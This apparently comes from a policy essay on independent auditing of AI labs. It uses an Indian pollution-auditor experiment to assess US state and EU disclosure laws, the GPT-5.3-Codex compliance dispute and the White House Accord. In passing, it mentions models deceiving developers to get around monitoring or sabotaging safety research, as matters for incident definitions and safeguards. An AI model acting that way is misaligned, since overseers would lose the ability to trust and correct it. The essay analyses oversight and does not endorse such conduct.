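The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the agency made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system lowered this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the change did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

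The plants with assigned auditors also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

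Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treated group got all of them. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. Still, the study is strong evidence that auditors skew their findings to please the clients who pay them, and that different incentives can largely prevent this.

AI labs could adopt the payment system more easily than the repeated measurements. A second team can rerun an automated test and compare the scores, but an auditor must also judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and honest experts may disagree about that.

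Random checks also deter less when there are few companies to audit. If each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. An auditor who falsifies audits of two labs has only a 36% chance, so an AI regulator would have to recheck a much larger share of audits to deter falsification equally well. The regulator would also need power over the labs. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and without that threat the factories might have ignored even honest audits.

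### What the disclosure laws require

Under California's SB 53, a company that develops the most capable models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not require the company to hire an outside auditor, only to describe its approach to using third parties.

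California officials receive some safety information that the public doesn't. Developers send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, California will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years, so an investigator may be able to check later whether the explanation was honest.

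New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text largely copies California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Legislators dropped outside audits from the final law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026) and cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

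Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor who knows the field and has no financial conflict of interest (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show their compliance in another way.

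| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Main duties from January 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; summaries of risk tests for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
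| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | Full audit reports | Full safety framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
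| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws differ most in their penalties. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

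Illinois has the strongest audit rule of the three states, but it lets each lab hire its own auditor, as Gujarat let its plants do before the experiment. California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Validation may keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat certified its auditors too, and many of them still filed false readings. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its oversight. A state could use a similar charge to pay auditors itself and assign them to labs.

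### The break-in that no law made OpenAI report

The Hugging Face break-in was the first major test of incident reporting under SB 53, and the law did not lead to a report. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, one that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. LawAI considers it far from clear whether the break-in triggered any of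 the three states' reporting rules.

These definitions leave out near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to learn from because nobody has been hurt yet. The EU's code comes closer to covering the break-in because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But it's uncertain how far the code applies to a prototype a company never offered for sale. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

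### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

SB 53 turns a lab's own framework into an enforceable rule, so a badly worded framework can cause a legal dispute. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch.

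OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on long-running tasks, which sounds close to working independently for long periods. But the card also says that users can steer the model as it works, so the description does not settle whether the model has that ability.

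California's attorney general appears to have taken no public action over the release. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's AI agents and relies on other laws. The claim therefore remains unproven, but OpenAI's answer to it is still a problem, because a company that can clarify an ambiguous rule in the document accompanying a launch is judging its own compliance. An independent auditor could have asked what the rule meant before the launch. The vaguer promises in OpenAI's later framework for regulators make such a claim harder to bring.

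### The White House Accord and calls for binding rules

At the federal level, the labs have made only voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

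The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet.

If the companies keep to these dates, their directors will get something close to what Schuett proposed. The public may learn nothing from the audits, because the one-page accord doesn't require auditors to publish what they find. It also doesn't say how they should work. Each company can presumably pick its own auditor, and there is no penalty for missing a date. President Trump calls the accord "morally binding". Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report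 to boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

The government has not been very open either. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the government told a few companies it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Companies that have not seen the framework may hesitate to submit their models, and outsiders cannot judge what a successful review means.

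Many people in the industry want more than voluntary promises. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Any agreement to slow development would depend on outside checks, because a lab that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too.

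In November, Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, a lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab could notice problems that an audit at launch would miss, such as the agents' behaviour at OpenAI between May and July. In September, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first such evaluator, but it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report.

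Congress is considering a bill with some similar features, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July. It includes independent evaluation and stronger internal risk management.

### Capture, cost, leaks and box-ticking

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large lab can bear the cost of an audit more easily than a small competitor. If a yearly audit cost $10 million, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's at its recent pace. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies from most duties, though the cost would still be significant for a company just above the threshold. Anthropic may support the Illinois law partly out of self-interest, but that doesn't make the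 audits less useful.

Capture is a more serious danger if the labs write the standards. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to write them, and they could agree on tests that all of them already pass. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The labs' main worry about on-site evaluators is that they will take secrets to a competitor. The negotiators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator while a colleague listens, and an evaluator who can work for only one lab at a time depends more on that lab's goodwill. Paying evaluators from a public fund would reduce that dependence.

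TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some merit, since experts disagree on how to measure many of the risks. But auditors who avoid every subjective question can confirm only that a lab has a framework, held the required meetings and filed its reports on time. A lab could pass such an audit even if its framework required little and its tests were weak.

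Schuett mentions a related concern from financial auditing, that companies may care more about being seen to have an audit than about its findings. A lab can prepare for a scheduled review, just as a factory can run its filters only on inspection day. An AI auditor could instead choose a few tests without notice and rerun them on the model that customers or employees are using.
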